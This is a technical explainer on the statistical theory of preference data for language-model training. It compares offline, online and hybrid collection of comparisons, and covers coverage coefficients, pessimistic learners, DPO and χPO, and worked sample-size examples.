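# Offline, online and hybrid collection of preference data: what has been proved about when each is enough

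## Three ways to collect comparisons, and what a proof of separation shows

Preference training is a stage in building a language model when developers adjust it towards responses that people prefer. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks one, and that choice is called a comparison, or preference label. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to 2011, when two groups independently proposed that a learning system infer its objective from qualitative feedback, such as preferences between pairs, instead of numerical rewards written by a designer. The common name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came later.

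People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, but collecting many careful comparisons is still expensive and slow, so it matters when developers do it. They can collect all the comparisons before training starts (offline collection), ask for more while the model is learning (online collection), or start with an existing set and add to it during training (hybrid collection). Theorists have proved results in favour of each, and some of these results appear to contradict one another. Most of these apparent contradictions arise because the theorems concern different objectives, make different assumptions about the data, or count different things.

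### Rewards, choices and the objective

In this theory a language model is a policy π: for a prompt x it gives each possible response y a probability π(y|x). Most of the theory treats the whole response as one action and ignores the fact that the model writes it token by token. Each response has a hidden number r(x,y), its reward, and annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

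Two options with equal rewards each win half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a lead of 2 and 99.3% for a lead of 5. The model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also makes large gaps hard to measure, because when nearly every label favors the same option, another label adds almost no information about the size of the gap. That is why many error bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023), this factor is one over the smallest slope of σ on that range. For rewards between 0 and 5 it is about 150, and the number of comparisons in the bound grows with its square.

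Developers do not simply maximise the estimated reward, since the estimate is wrong somewhere and an optimiser tends to find the place. They penalise the policy for departing from a reference policy π_ref, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The KL-regularised objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))],

with the responses y coming from π itself. The KL divergence is the average, over π's own responses, of log(π/π_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π ever produces a response to which π_ref gives probability zero. The weight β sets the price of departing. The best policy has a closed form:

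π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Solve this equation for r and substitute it into the objective, which for each prompt turns into β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The policy affects only the last term, and only π = π* brings that term to zero. A large β keeps the result near the reference policy, while a small β moves the probability onto the highest-reward responses among those that the reference policy can produce at all.

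Some theorems use a different objective. Zhan and colleagues measure the shortfall in plain expected reward, with no KL term, as do Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. A result for one objective may not hold for the other.

### From comparisons to a policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual form of the older training route, which uses a reward model. Developers start with a model already fine-tuned on good examples. This model writes the pairs of responses that annotators judge, and it also serves as the reference policy. Developers then fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. Finally, they train the policy with reinforcement learning, typically using proximal policy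 optimisation (PPO). The current policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO updates the policy to raise J, with the estimated reward in place of the true one. This last phase generates a lot of new text, none of which annotators judge.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shorter route, direct preference optimisation (DPO). It starts by turning the closed form round:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

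Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. But Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from another. What remains gives the probability of each human choice in terms of the policy alone, and developers can therefore fit the policy to the comparisons directly. They minimise

L(π) = − average of log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

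where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. A gradient step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, most strongly on pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round. There is no separate reward model and no sampling during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the PPO route at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. The two routes aim at the same objective and can start from the same file of comparisons. Whether they finish at the same policy depends on what that file covers.

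### What "online" can mean

In offline collection, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons, all collected before training starts. In online collection, the learner obtains new comparisons during training, and the choice of pairs may depend on earlier labels. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical loop: draw a prompt, generate two responses with the current policy, ask which is better, add the answer to the dataset, refit the policy, and repeat. Hybrid collection combines a fixed set of comparisons with a limited number of new ones.

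The literature uses these words more loosely. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls PPO online because it draws fresh responses from the current model, even though all the human labels were collected before training. The paper's own algorithm, HyPO, is "hybrid" in the same sense, because it runs DPO on a fixed set of comparisons and uses unlabelled samples from the current model to estimate the KL penalty. If the terms are defined by when human judgements are collected, both PPO and HyPO are offline. The paper mentions methods that add new preference labels but leaves their analysis to later work.

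A learner can also get new labels without new responses. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) analyses a learner that requests comparisons only between behaviours already in a fixed dataset, picking them either uniformly or by how uncertain its current estimate is. A developer can also get new labels without adapting to the first batch, by sending a second batch of responses from the reference policy to be labelled.

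A developer can also choose pairs well without adapting to the annotators' answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the two responses whose difference the earlier pairs cover worst. This rule uses the earlier pairs but not the answers to them, so if the description of the responses is fixed, a developer could list every pair before annotation begins.

| Procedure | New labels during training | New responses from the current model | Pairs depend on earlier labels |
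|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on a fixed dataset | no | no | no |
| Reward model, then PPO | no | yes | no |
| HyPO | no | yes | no |
| Second batch from the reference policy | yes | no | no |
| Most uncertain pairs from a fixed pool | yes | no | yes |
| Labelling the current model's own responses | yes | yes | yes |

In the bottom row, each new pair depends on earlier labels indirectly, because those labels shaped the current model, which generates the pair. Responses are not chosen for being uncertain or potentially good. Choosing them for those reasons is deliberate exploration, which algorithms often implement through optimism, meaning that they value an uncertain option at the high end of its plausible range.

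### Coverage

Let μ(y|x) be the distribution from which the responses in a dataset came. The simplest coverage coefficient of a policy π is the largest density ratio,

C(π) = max over x and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x),

with 0/0 counting as 0. A value of 1 means that the data look just like the policy's own output. A value of 10 means that the policy produces some response ten times as often as the data contain it. The coefficient is useful because it converts errors: if a reward estimate has a certain average squared error on the data, its average squared error on π's responses is at most C(π) times as large.

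Global coverage requires a single finite bound on this ratio for every policy under consideration. Single-policy coverage requires a bound for only one good policy, usually π*. Chi and colleagues call single-policy coverage a much weaker assumption, and algorithms that need only this condition tend to use pessimism, meaning they value an uncertain option at the low end of its range. Song and colleagues use an intermediate condition, in which a bound holds for every policy within a given KL distance of the reference policy.

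An example with one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, shows how much these numbers can differ. Suppose the reference policy produces them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the dataset has the same proportions, and exp(r/β) equals 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying the probabilities by these values gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, which add up to Z = 1.6, so π* has probabilities 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The density ratios of π* to the dataset are 0.625, 1.25 and 2.5, and the single-policy coefficient is the largest of these, 2.5. The global coefficient is 1/0.1 = 10, because its worst case is a policy that always answers C.

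Without the KL penalty, the best policy always answers C, and the single-policy coefficient is 10 as well. If the dataset instead holds only A and B while the reference policy stays the same, the single-policy coefficient is infinite. If the reference policy also produces only A and B, half the time each, then π* gives A, B and C probabilities 1/3, 2/3 and 0. The single-policy coefficient falls to 4/3, while the global one is infinite.

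When the data come from the reference policy, π*/π_ref equals exp(r/β)/Z, which is at most exp(R/β) for rewards between 0 and R. Single-policy coverage of π* therefore always holds formally, but the ratio can be very large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, it is only guaranteed to stay below about 22,000. Zhan and colleagues also show that a ratio of C at each step can become C^H over a trajectory of H steps, so a ratio of just 1.1 per token may compound to nearly 14,000 over a hundred tokens.

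### Why pairs need coverage

Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so no number of comparisons can determine the reward of a single response. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the constant does not change π* either. To find π*, a dataset therefore needs to determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt.

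A dataset can have a small density ratio for every policy and still not identify the best response. Suppose there are four responses, and annotators compare only A with B and C with D. Each response makes up a quarter of the data, so the density ratio of any policy is at most 4. But adding 100 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the choice probabilities in the dataset, so no number of labels can show which pair contains the best response. For a finite list of unrelated responses, Zhu and colleagues state the requirement as a condition on a graph in which a line joins every two responses that annotators have compared. The lines must connect the whole list, directly or through other responses.

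Zhan and colleagues define their coefficient over pairs of responses. For each candidate reward function, they measure the error in the reward difference between two responses. They divide the average error on pairs that matter (one response from the target policy, one from a baseline distribution) by the root-mean-square error on the pairs in the data. The coefficient is the largest value of this ratio over all candidate reward functions. If developers draw the two responses of each pair independently, and the baseline is the distribution of the second response, the coefficient is at most the square root of the density ratio between the target policy and the distribution of the first response. The simple ratio on single responses is therefore a safe guide under independent drawing, a condition that the A–B and C–D dataset violates.

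With linear rewards the coefficient has an explicit formula. Describe each response by a feature vector φ(x,y) and suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. Let Σ be the average, over the n pairs in the data, of (φ(y₁) − φ(y₀))(φ(y₁) − φ(y₀))ᵀ, the covariance matrix of the feature differences. The coefficient of a policy is

‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector and v is a baseline vector. It is large when the policy differs from the baseline in a direction along which the compared responses hardly ever differed. The baseline is there because only differences count. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two responses whose features are (1,1) and (1,0). Every comparison varies the second feature and none varies the first. With v = 0 the coefficient for always choosing (1,1) is infinite, although the data answer the only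 question that matters. With v = (1,0) it is at most 1.

Linearity can make a dataset useful even when the density ratio is infinite. Suppose A, B and C have the features (1,0), (½,½) and (0,1), an arrangement that Song and colleagues use, and every comparison sets A against B. The density ratio for always answering C is infinite because C never appears in the data. With A as the baseline, the linear coefficient is 2, because the reward gap between A and C is exactly twice the gap between A and B. The data and the target policy are the same in both calculations, so the improvement comes entirely from assuming that rewards are linear in these features, and it disappears if that assumption is false.

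### What a separation has to contain

A separation is a class of problems on which one way of collecting comparisons provably needs far fewer of them than another. Proving it takes two theorems. The first is an upper bound for the better protocol, showing that some method reaches a stated accuracy with n comparisons on every problem in the class. The second is a minimax lower bound for the worse protocol, showing that every possible method needs many more than n comparisons to reach that accuracy on at least one problem in the class. That problem may differ from method to method.

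The usual way to prove a separation is to find two problems that produce the same or nearly the same data but have different best answers. Suppose that A and B both have reward ½, and that C has reward 1 in one problem and 0 in the other. The dataset compares only A with B. In both problems the labels are fair coin flips, so any method answers C with the same overall probability p in both, however many labels it has. It loses (1 − p)/2 of expected reward where C is good and p/2 where C is bad, so it loses at least ¼ in one of the two problems. A learner that can compare C with A would see C win about 62% of the time in the first problem and 38% in the second. By Hoeffding's inequality, 154 such comparisons are enough to tell the two problems apart with 99% confidence.

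This small example gives a complete separation, but any of three changes removes it. If the offline developer can choose the pairs in advance, C goes into the dataset and the gap closes. If the class is restricted to problems in which the data cover the best policy, the problem in which C is good is excluded and the lower bound no longer holds. The separation also disappears if the dataset stays the same but the objective is KL-regularised, with a reference policy that produces only A and B, half the time each. Answering C then incurs an infinite penalty, the reference policy is optimal in both problems, and the learner needs no labels.

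Zhan and colleagues prove a separation between kinds of feedback, not between ways of collecting it. It concerns tasks with several steps, where one can measure coverage step by step or over whole trajectories. Step-wise coverage is enough in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the data include the reward of each step, as *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. It is not enough when the data are comparisons of whole trajectories. In that case, for any step-wise bound above 1 and at least two steps, every method has an expected loss on some problem in the class that stays above a constant however large the dataset grows.

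Upper and lower bounds for a single protocol can also match, which settles how many samples that protocol needs on the class of problems considered. Chi and colleagues present matching bounds for ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Up to logarithmic factors, S·C/((1−γ)³ε²) samples are both sufficient and necessary, where S is the number of states, C the single-policy coefficient, γ the discount on future rewards and ε the permitted error.

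A lower bound for one algorithm proves less than one that covers every algorithm. Song and colleagues show that DPO can fail where the reward-model approach succeeds, but both methods use the same comparisons. The result therefore separates the two algorithms and leaves open what other methods could learn from those labels.

Comparing two upper bounds does not prove which protocol is better. An upper bound only limits how large the error can be, and it may be loose because the proof is crude. For example, when annotators rank K responses at once, a developer can fit the whole ranking or split it into pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the error bound for fitting the whole ranking has an extra factor of K⁴ under the square root, which suggests that splitting is better. But they also show that fitting the whole ranking is more accurate with enough data, and they think the K⁴ probably comes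 from a loose analysis.

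## The case that a fixed dataset is enough when it covers a good policy

If a dataset covers one good policy, a learner can find a policy nearly as good without collecting more labels, even if the dataset has little or no data elsewhere. The learner has to be pessimistic, because the guarantee does not extend to a greedy learner, which acts on its best estimate. The proof is easiest to follow when rewards are linear.

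### Linear rewards and the pessimistic policy

Zhu and colleagues work with linear rewards, r(x,y) = θ*·φ(x,y), with d features. For a language model, the features could be what the pre-trained network computes just before its last layer. The learner estimates the unknown weights θ* by maximum likelihood, which gives θ̂. The accuracy of θ̂ depends on the direction. If the compared responses often differed in some feature, many labels carry information about its weight, and if they hardly ever did, almost none do. The covariance matrix Σ of the feature differences keeps track of this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

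√((θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ (θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ ρ, where ρ = c·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Here n is the number of comparisons, c is a universal constant, and κ is the slope factor from the previous section, which grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. When Σ has no inverse, the learner adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ̂ that is short in directions the comparisons tested well and long in the others.

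The proof uses the fact that the log-likelihood curves downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least 1/κ when distances are measured with Σ. Its slope at the true weights is pure noise, of size about √(d/n). With a slope that small, the peak cannot be far from the true weights, and dividing the slope by the curvature gives ρ.

The pessimistic learner gives each policy the lowest value that any weights in the ellipsoid would assign to it. This minimum has a formula:

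pessimistic value of π = θ̂·(φ̄ − v) − ρ·‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄ − v)‖,

where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector and v the baseline vector. The first term is the estimated reward relative to the baseline. The second is the radius of the ellipsoid times the linear coverage coefficient from the previous section, so a policy loses value in proportion to how badly the data cover it. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest pessimistic value. Write V(π) for plain expected reward, with no KL term. Then

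V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ρ·‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ̄* − v)‖,

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of π*, here the policy with the highest V. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, because ρ shrinks as 1/√n. Twice the coverage coefficient also takes four times as many.

Only the coverage of π* appears in the bound. This follows from splitting the shortfall into three differences: V(π*) minus the pessimistic value of π*, the pessimistic value of π* minus that of π̂, and the pessimistic value of π̂ minus V(π̂), with all values relative to the baseline. The second difference cannot be positive, because the learner chose π̂ for having the highest pessimistic value. The third cannot be positive either, because a pessimistic value never exceeds the true one as long as the ellipsoid contains θ*. The shortfall is therefore at most the first difference, which is the amount by which pessimism undervalues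 π*. For a greedy learner, the third difference is the overestimate of whatever policy it chose, and the data may not cover that policy at all.

The argument also works with any other policy in place of π*. The learner's guarantee therefore holds relative to every policy at once, with a separate coverage coefficient for each.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a minimax lower bound. When d is above 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is large enough, every method that uses the dataset has a shortfall of at least order Λ√(d/n) on some problem whose coefficient is at most Λ. No other way of using the same labels can improve on the pessimistic policy by more than a constant factor. The proof uses problems with weights of bounded size, so it leaves open whether the exponential factor κ is necessary.

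### How one wrong label misleads a greedy learner

Zhu and colleagues also construct a dataset on which the greedy learner fails and the pessimistic one succeeds. There is one prompt with four responses. Two features matter, with true weights −1 and 0.1. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 compare A with B, and one compares B with C. B's true reward is 1 lower than C's, so B wins that comparison with probability 0.27. The table shows what happens when B wins and n is large.

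| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward | Pessimistic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1,1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 | stays large |
| B | (1,0) | −1 | about 1.4 | stays large |
| C | (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0,1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 | shrinks as 1/√n |

Only the B–C comparison gives information about the first weight. If B wins, maximum likelihood sets that weight to its largest permitted value, and the greedy learner answers A or B, losing at least 1. The proof also allows for some unfavorable results in the other comparisons, and shows that the expected loss is above 0.1 however large n is.

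The pessimistic learner starts from the same estimates. Its uncertainty along the first feature is ρ√n, which does not shrink as n grows because ρ falls only as 1/√n, so the penalty on A and B stays large enough to cancel their inflated estimates. D, the best response, has a coverage coefficient of √(n/(n−1)), which is nearly 1. Although D appears in none of the comparisons, it differs from C in the same way that A differs from B, and the learner has n − 1 labels on that difference.

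The example shows that good coverage of π* alone does not protect a greedy learner. But it relies on the share of B–C comparisons falling as 1/n, which makes the dataset more lopsided as it grows. If a fixed fraction of the pairs compared B with C, the greedy learner would eventually get the sign right.

Pessimism also has a drawback. The learner chooses C over D, and so loses 0.1, until the radius ρ falls below about 0.1. With weights of length up to 2, as in the proof, κ is about 290. If the unspecified constant c were 1, the learner would need tens of millions of comparisons to reach that radius with 95% confidence.

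Zhan and colleagues study tasks in which the learner takes several steps and the preference data are comparisons of single actions. They prove that a greedy learner succeeds if the data cover the situations that the best policy reaches, if one action in each pair comes from a distribution that covers all actions, and if near-ties for the best action are rare.

### Beyond linear rewards

Developers usually train the whole reward model rather than keeping its features fixed. For rewards that are not linear in the weights, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that does not vanish as n grows. They leave removing this term as an open problem.

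Zhan and colleagues avoid it by dropping the ellipsoid. Their method, FREEHAND, works with any class of bounded reward functions that contains the true reward. It finds the function in the class with the highest likelihood, then keeps every function whose log-likelihood is within a fixed margin of that maximum. The margin depends on log N, where N is roughly the number of functions needed to approximate the class. Finally, it chooses the policy with the greatest worst-case advantage over a baseline distribution, where the worst case is taken over the remaining functions.

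To come within ε of a target policy in plain expected reward, the method needs at most about

C²·κ²·log(N/δ)/ε²

comparisons, up to a constant. C is the coefficient for pairs of responses from the previous section, and it involves only the target policy and the baseline. For linear rewards log N is about d, so the bound agrees with the earlier one up to logarithmic factors. Zhan and colleagues also show that no method can avoid this dependence on coverage. When the density ratio over whole trajectories is at most C_tr, the expected shortfall on the hardest problem is at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/n) for large n.

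These results concern the number of labels, not computing time. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the last step, searching for a policy while an adversary picks the reward function, is computationally hard in general. For practical use, they suggest replacing the constraint on the reward function with a penalty term. Another way to be pessimistic is to subtract from each trajectory's reward the largest disagreement between any two plausible reward functions. According to *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, that is also intractable for general function classes.

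### Why the χ² penalty gives pessimism and the KL penalty does not

The KL penalty that developers already include in the objective looks like a simple substitute for pessimism. Zhu and colleagues say their analysis provides a rationale for penalties of this kind. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to fill that role. They study overoptimisation, in which the true quality of a model's responses falls while the estimated reward keeps rising. This could happen because the dataset lacks the necessary information or because the algorithm uses the information badly. In the second case, a better algorithm can help without new labels.

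A penalty that produces pessimism has to grow with the possible error in the estimated reward. Let the dataset come from the reference policy, and let s be the root-mean-square error, on that data, in the estimated reward differences. Define the average density ratio

C₁(π) = E[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π.

It is never larger than the maximum ratio. In the three-response example of the previous section it is 1.33 for π*, where the maximum is 2.5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on π's responses is at most √C₁(π)·s. An elementary inequality then gives, for any β > 0,

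√C₁(π)·s ≤ (β/2)·C₁(π) + s²/(2β).

The χ² divergence of π from π_ref is (C₁(π) − 1)/2. Subtracting β times this divergence from the estimated reward therefore cancels the first term on the right, apart from a constant that is the same for every policy. The remaining term, s²/(2β), does not depend on the policy either, so the penalty offsets the error that moving away from the data could cause, however far π moves.

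The KL divergence can grow much more slowly than C₁. Suppose a policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy produces once in a thousand times, and spreads the other half in proportion to the reference. Its KL divergence is about 2.8 and its C₁ is about 250. If the reference policy produces the response only once in a million times, C₁ rises to about 250,000, which makes the bound on the squared error a thousand times larger. The KL divergence rises only to 6.2, so the KL penalty little more than doubles.

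Huang and colleagues build the χ² penalty into DPO. In DPO, the implied reward of a response is β log z, where z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Their algorithm, χPO, uses β(z + log z) instead and clips very large reward differences. It is derived in the same way as DPO, but from an objective that subtracts β times the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. The χ² term makes the algorithm pessimistic. The KL term is needed because the best policy under a χ² penalty alone can give a response probability zero, and the formula that links policy to reward then fails. With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty produces a response at most about 1 + R/β times as often as the reference policy does. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11 times, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

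The guarantee for χPO concerns plain expected reward. It assumes that the policy class contains the best policy for the combined penalty. For every policy π at once, and up to constants,

V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ K·√(C₁(π)·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C₁(π) + K²·log(|Π|/δ)/(β·n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and K grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The first term is ordinary estimation error. The second is bias: a heavy penalty holds the learner back from π even when its reward estimates are right. The third is the overoptimisation that remains, and it grows as the penalty weakens. With the best β all three terms have the size of the first.

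A small example shows how the two penalties differ. Suppose the dataset has n comparisons. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward ½, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), and the rest of the time it gives a fourth response, with reward 0. One rare response has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the learner does not know which is which. There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. The two candidate reward functions then fit the data equally well, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

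Suppose that it does, with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n ≈ 0.032. DPO gives the bad response more than 99.9% of the time and loses ½ relative to always giving the safe one. χPO gives it 0.8% of the time and loses about 0.004.

Raising β to 0.145 cuts DPO's loss here to about 0.03, still more than seven times that of χPO. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that DPO's error can fall exponentially more slowly than χPO's even with the best β. So some overoptimisation comes from the algorithm, and a different penalty removes it without new data. In either case, the learner does not find the good rare response, which never appeared in the data.

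The result also depends on the Bradley–Terry model. For general preferences, which may be circular, the aim becomes a policy that no other policy beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage cannot guarantee finding such a policy. A version of χPO that trains against its own responses succeeds under a stronger coverage condition that is still much weaker than global coverage.

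### Faster rates for the KL-regularised objective

All the upper bounds so far concern plain expected reward, and they require a number of comparisons of order 1/ε². When the goal is the KL-regularised objective J itself, the order can drop to 1/ε. Earlier analyses reached this rate only under global coverage, or needed only single-policy coverage but had the slower rate. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, combine the faster rate with the weaker condition. Up to logarithmic factors, their method comes within ε of the best J after

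D²·log N/(β·ε)

samples. N again measures the size of the reward class. To compute D², take a response and find the two candidate reward functions that disagree most about it, relative to their average disagreement on the data. Square that ratio, then average over the responses of π*, which from here on is the policy that maximises J. The main theorem is for noisy numerical rewards on data from the reference policy, and Zhao and colleagues extend it to Bradley–Terry comparisons with a similar rate.

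The faster rate comes from the shape of J near its maximum. As the previous section showed, J(π*) − J(π) = β·KL(π ‖ π*). The learner puts its estimated reward r̂ into the closed form, so its policy is π* with each response reweighted by exp(e/β), where e = r̂ − r is the error in the estimate. Let π_t be the policy reweighted by exp(t·e/β), so that t = 0 gives π* and t = 1 gives the learned policy. Differentiating the KL divergence with respect to t and integrating back yields

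J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β)) · max over t of E[e²], with responses drawn from π_t.

The loss is proportional to the squared error because the objective is smooth and therefore nearly flat around its maximum, where a small error lowers it very little. Squared errors shrink as 1/n, whereas the loss in plain reward is proportional to the error itself and shrinks as 1/√n. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that many analyses of this objective rest on such an argument, using a Taylor expansion with the mean value theorem. The paper obtains the same 1/ε rate for the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction.

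The intermediate policies π_t may still put high probability on responses that the data do not cover. Zhao and colleagues solve this with pessimism, subtracting from each estimated reward a margin that reflects its uncertainty. With high probability, e is then zero or negative for every response, so the factor exp(t·e/β) is smallest where the error is largest. As t grows, probability moves away from the badly estimated responses, and the average of e² never increases. The average is therefore largest at t = 0, where the responses come from π*, so it is enough for the data to cover π*.

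The bound is larger when β is small. If D²·log N is 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 1,000 samples at β = 0.1, compared with 10,000 at a rate of 1/ε². At β = 0.01 the two are equal, and below that the faster rate is no longer an advantage. Coverage can also get worse, since a smaller β lets π* move further from the reference policy.

The 1/ε rate is consistent with the lower bounds for plain reward. A policy within ε of the best J can fall short of another policy π in plain reward by as much as ε + β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). To reduce the second term to ε, the learner has to set β to ε/KL(π ‖ π_ref), which turns 1/(β·ε) into KL(π ‖ π_ref)/ε².

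Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C(π*)·log N/(β·ε), where C(π*) is the maximum density ratio. This bound does not match the upper bound exactly, because C(π*) and D² can differ by more than a constant factor, but it does imply that some dependence on the coverage of π* is unavoidable at this rate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise describes single-policy coverage as necessary and sufficient for this objective.

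The coverage coefficient disappears from the bound with certain other penalties of the form E[f(π/π_ref)], where the expectation is over the reference policy. The KL divergence uses f(z) = z log z, whose curvature 1/z shrinks as the density ratio z grows. Zhao and colleagues show that if the curvature of f is always at least some α > 0, about log N/(α·β·ε) samples are enough with no coverage condition, even for a greedy learner. The χ² divergence meets this curvature requirement with α = 1. Coverage still matters, because the objective now heavily penalizes responses that are rare in the data, so the best policy under it is one that the data already cover.

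### A coefficient the learner cannot compute

For plain reward and for the KL-regularised objective, the guarantees depend on how well the data cover a policy that the learner does not know. The learner can estimate how well the data cover a given response. Zhao and colleagues note that it can do this by counting when there are few possible responses, with the covariance matrix when rewards are linear, and with heuristics for neural networks. But to compute the coverage coefficient of π*, the learner would also need to know which responses π* produces.

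The pessimistic methods of Zhu and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues choose a policy without using the coefficient as an input. They need only a radius or a margin, which depends on n, δ, the size of the reward class and, for the radius, the range of the rewards. Because their bounds hold for all target policies at once, the learner competes with the best of the well-covered policies without having to identify it. If the baseline is the distribution that produced the data, its coefficient relative to itself is zero, so with high probability the learned policy is at least as good as the policy that produced the data.

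χPO depends more on the unknown coefficient, because the best β is a function of it, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose that value from the data. A β chosen without this knowledge still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons then grows with C₁² instead of C₁. For a policy with C₁ = 10, that means ten times as many labels.

The problem is more serious when a developer has to decide whether to stop collecting data. With linear rewards, the learner can compute a valid upper limit on its shortfall by subtracting the pessimistic value of its chosen policy from the highest optimistic value of any policy. That limit is small only if the data rule out every competing policy, which takes something close to global coverage. In the example with responses A to D, the pessimistic learner eventually chooses the best response, D. But its optimistic value for B stays high no matter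 how often annotators compare A with B, so it can never confirm that D is better. A few dozen comparisons of B with C would probably be enough to confirm it, but an offline learner cannot request them.

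## Why no method can recover what a fixed dataset leaves out

Pessimism stops a learner from overvaluing responses that the data do not cover. But neither pessimism nor any other method using the same labels can determine whether one of those responses is better than every response in the dataset.

### Two worlds with the same data

We can simplify the rewards in the earlier example of a separation, where the dataset compares only A with B and never includes C. A and B now both have reward 0, and C has reward 1 in the first world and −1 in the second.

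As before, the labels are the same coin flips in both worlds, so an offline method outputs C with the same overall probability q in both. It loses 1 − q of expected reward in the first world and q in the second, and one of these losses is at least ½, however many labels the method has.

A pessimistic learner sets q to 0, which loses nothing in the second world and 1 in the first. An optimistic learner does the reverse, and a coin flip loses ½ in each. The guarantee for pessimism in the previous section still holds, but it gives no finite bound on the loss relative to the policy that always answers C, because that policy's coverage coefficient is infinite.

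An online learner can ask annotators to compare C with A. Suppose it does so m times and goes with the majority. In the first world C wins each comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.731, and in the second with probability 0.269. The majority is wrong only if the share of correct labels falls at least 0.231 below its expected value of 0.731. Hoeffding's inequality says that an average of m independent labels falls short by t or more with probability at most exp(−2mt²). Here that is

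exp(−2m · 0.231²) = exp(−0.1068m),

which is at most 0.05 once m reaches ln(20)/0.1068 ≈ 28.1. So 29 comparisons are enough, and the learner's expected loss is then at most 0.05 in either world. Hoeffding's inequality is cautious. An exact binomial calculation puts the error after 29 comparisons at about 0.4%, and 11 comparisons already bring it just under 5%.

The same limit exists in ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees numerical rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller shortfall than the policy that produced the data when the single-policy coverage coefficient is infinite. The theorem concerns the worst problem in a class, so a learner can still improve on that policy in some problems. If B were worse than A in the example above, the labels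 would show it, and the learner could improve by never answering B.

### When the missing response is only rare

The model that writes the responses will often give C a small probability p instead of zero. If it writes the two responses in each pair independently, a pair contains exactly one C with probability 2p(1 − p), or about 2p. Comparing C with B is as useful as comparing it with A, because A and B have the same reward. The dataset therefore needs about 14.5/p pairs to contain 29 informative ones on average. At p = 0.001, that is about 14,500 pairs, and about 99.8% of their labels contain no information about C. For a 95% chance of at least 29 informative pairs, the dataset needs about 19,200.

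The policy that always answers C has a density ratio of 1/p, so the dataset needs 14.5 times as many pairs as its coverage coefficient. The coefficient converts the number of informative comparisons into the number a developer must pay for.

The figure of 14.5/p is specific to the majority vote, but every method needs on the order of 1/p pairs. The probability that a dataset of n pairs contains no informative pair is about exp(−2pn). In that case the learner is back in the two-world example, where it picks the wrong answer at least half the time in one of the worlds. Keeping the error at or below 5% in both worlds therefore requires ½·exp(−2pn) ≤ 0.05, which means at least 1.15/p pairs, or about 1,150 at p = 0.001.

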